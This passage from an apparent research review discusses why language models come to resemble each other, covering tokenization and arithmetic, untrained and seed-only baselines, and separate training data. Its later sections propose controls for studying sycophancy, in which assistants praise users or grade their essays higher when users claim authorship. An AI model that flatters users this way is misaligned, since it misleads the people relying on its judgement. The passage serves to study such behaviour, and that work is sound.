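Fu and colleagues tested eight released models, with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, and all scored above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Testing these models alone could not have shown that the result depends on the architecture, because none of them was an LSTM. For division by 7, seven models scored near or below 0, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.

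### A second route to the same trait

Models can also acquire the trait from arithmetic alone. A transformer that splits long numbers into three-digit chunks has to add them chunk by chunk. If the last chunks are 700 and 600, it must write 300 and carry 1, so each chunk of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000. Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, training favors embeddings that also reflect remainders after division by those numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on nine-digit addition, the probe was nearly perfect with either optimizer.

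They also trained transformers on sums of at most 999, where every number is a single token, so nothing has to be carried from one token to another. The scores stayed near 0, and the spikes varied with the optimizer and the random seed (the number that sets a model's random starting point).

Two models both learned six-digit addition, but one split numbers into three-digit chunks, while the other used a single token for most numbers. Only the first developed the trait. This is nearly a selection experiment, because the task was the same and only the pressure to work with remainders changed. The second model may also have struggled because each of its many number tokens appeared rarely in training.

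The remainders a model learns also depend on the number base. A model trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, while one trained in base 16 learned none. Three bases are too few to be sure why, but Fu and colleagues think it is because 10 and 15 are each the product of two different primes, which lets a model split the problem into smaller ones, whereas 16 is a power of 2.

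If the last digits of numbers can be read from a trained model's representations, the model could have learned to encode them by either route. Similarly, different training histories can produce the same rate of agreement in an assistant.

### Similarity before training

Architecture can make models similar even before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the internal activity of 14 models on 800 reasoning problems. Their main measure, CKA, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when problems that produce similar activity in one model also do so in the other. The trained models averaged 0.612, while untrained versions with random weights averaged 0.864.

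Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even unrelated models can have CKA scores well above zero, especially when their internal lists of numbers are long and the test has few examples. But Usama and Chang also found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones on a second measure, the share of each problem's five nearest neighbours that two models have in common. That share was 59 per cent for untrained models and 44 per cent for trained ones, while unrelated models would share about 0.6 per cent (5 / 799).

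The similarity between the untrained models was therefore real. The problems came from four different tests, so the models may have grouped them by length or format. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity between trained models to their shared architecture. That doesn't quite follow, because training could have replaced the original similarity with a learned one.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result using a different measure. Shang and colleagues rotated one model's internal space to align it with another's, then checked whether the step from one input to a second pointed in the same direction in both. Trained language models had an average similarity of 0.73 on image captions, while untrained models were near zero. Another of their measures was at least 0.87 everywhere,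 including in untrained models. Without the untrained control, it would have looked like the study's strongest evidence of convergence.

Researchers also disagree about whether larger models become more alike. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the increase in CKA with size largely disappeared, but inputs still had similar nearest neighbours across models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, and that in one family of models it turned an increase into a decrease.

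### Changing only the seed

Another way to set a baseline is to train the same model several times. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three architectures (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV) with six seeds each. For each seed, they trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onward, the 18 models' log-probabilities for words in test sentences had correlations of at least 0.93, even between architectures.

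Much of this agreement reflects simple statistics. Michaelov and colleagues predicted the models' log-probabilities from each word's frequency, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to the context. These three measures explained up to 98 per cent of the variation. The share was highest early in training, when the models mostly tracked word frequency, and later fell, though never below half. Larger transformers trained on a different collection of text went through the same phases. Two models that had learned only how common each word is would also agree closely, so a high correlation early in training is weak evidence of any deeper similarity.

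*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared transformers that differed only in their seeds. The models became more alike until about step 256, as they learned word frequencies, and then less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. On rare words, the models were less alike at the end of training than at the start.

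This can be consistent with correlations of 0.93 because Fehlauer and colleagues used a stricter measure. Two models that rank words in the same order but differ in confidence can have a correlation near 1 and still give quite different probabilities. If the seed alone can change predictions this much on rare words, chance may also explain some of the differences that Huang and Cai found between sibling assistants.

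### The same controls for flattery

A study of flattery could similarly distinguish surface from function. At the surface, it could measure how often an assistant praises a user's essay. To measure function, it could test whether the assistant grades the essay higher when the user claims to have written it. Two companies' assistants might share the habit of opening with a compliment, while only one has the more harmful failure of overrating bad essays.

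As a frequency-only control, researchers could randomly move compliments between the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning. The data would contain just as many compliments, but they would no longer depend on what the user had written or hoped to hear. If a model trained on the shuffled answers praised users as often as one trained on the originals but graded their essays fairly, the compliments alone would be poor evidence of sycophantic judgement.

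Researchers who change one shared factor at a time, such as the reward, should repeat each change in more than one architecture. Otherwise they might mistake a quirk of one model for a general rule, as with the optimizers.

An untrained model is a poor control for flattery itself because it writes gibberish, but it is needed to test claims that several companies' models represent flattery in the same way internally. Even with that control, the information a probe reads may have little effect on what the model does. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one model's activity whether its answer was correct, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probes relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers.

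### Models with separate training text

Text is the hardest shared factor to vary. Shang and colleagues call complete independence of training data "unattainable" for today's large models.

The closest to an exception is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its base model learned only from English text published before 1931. The developers also released a modern counterpart with the same architecture and training compute (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). If both base models gave in to users equally often, chatbot text on the web could not be the whole explanation.

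Even this separation is incomplete. Willison (2026, *Introducing talkie*) reports that the developers had trouble keeping later text out of the training data and used Claude models to judge the chat version's answers and write some of its practice conversations. The base model is therefore the better starting point for the experiment suggested earlier, which compares fine-tuning on people's answers with fine-tuning on an assistant's. No comparable model is available at the size of the leading commercial models.
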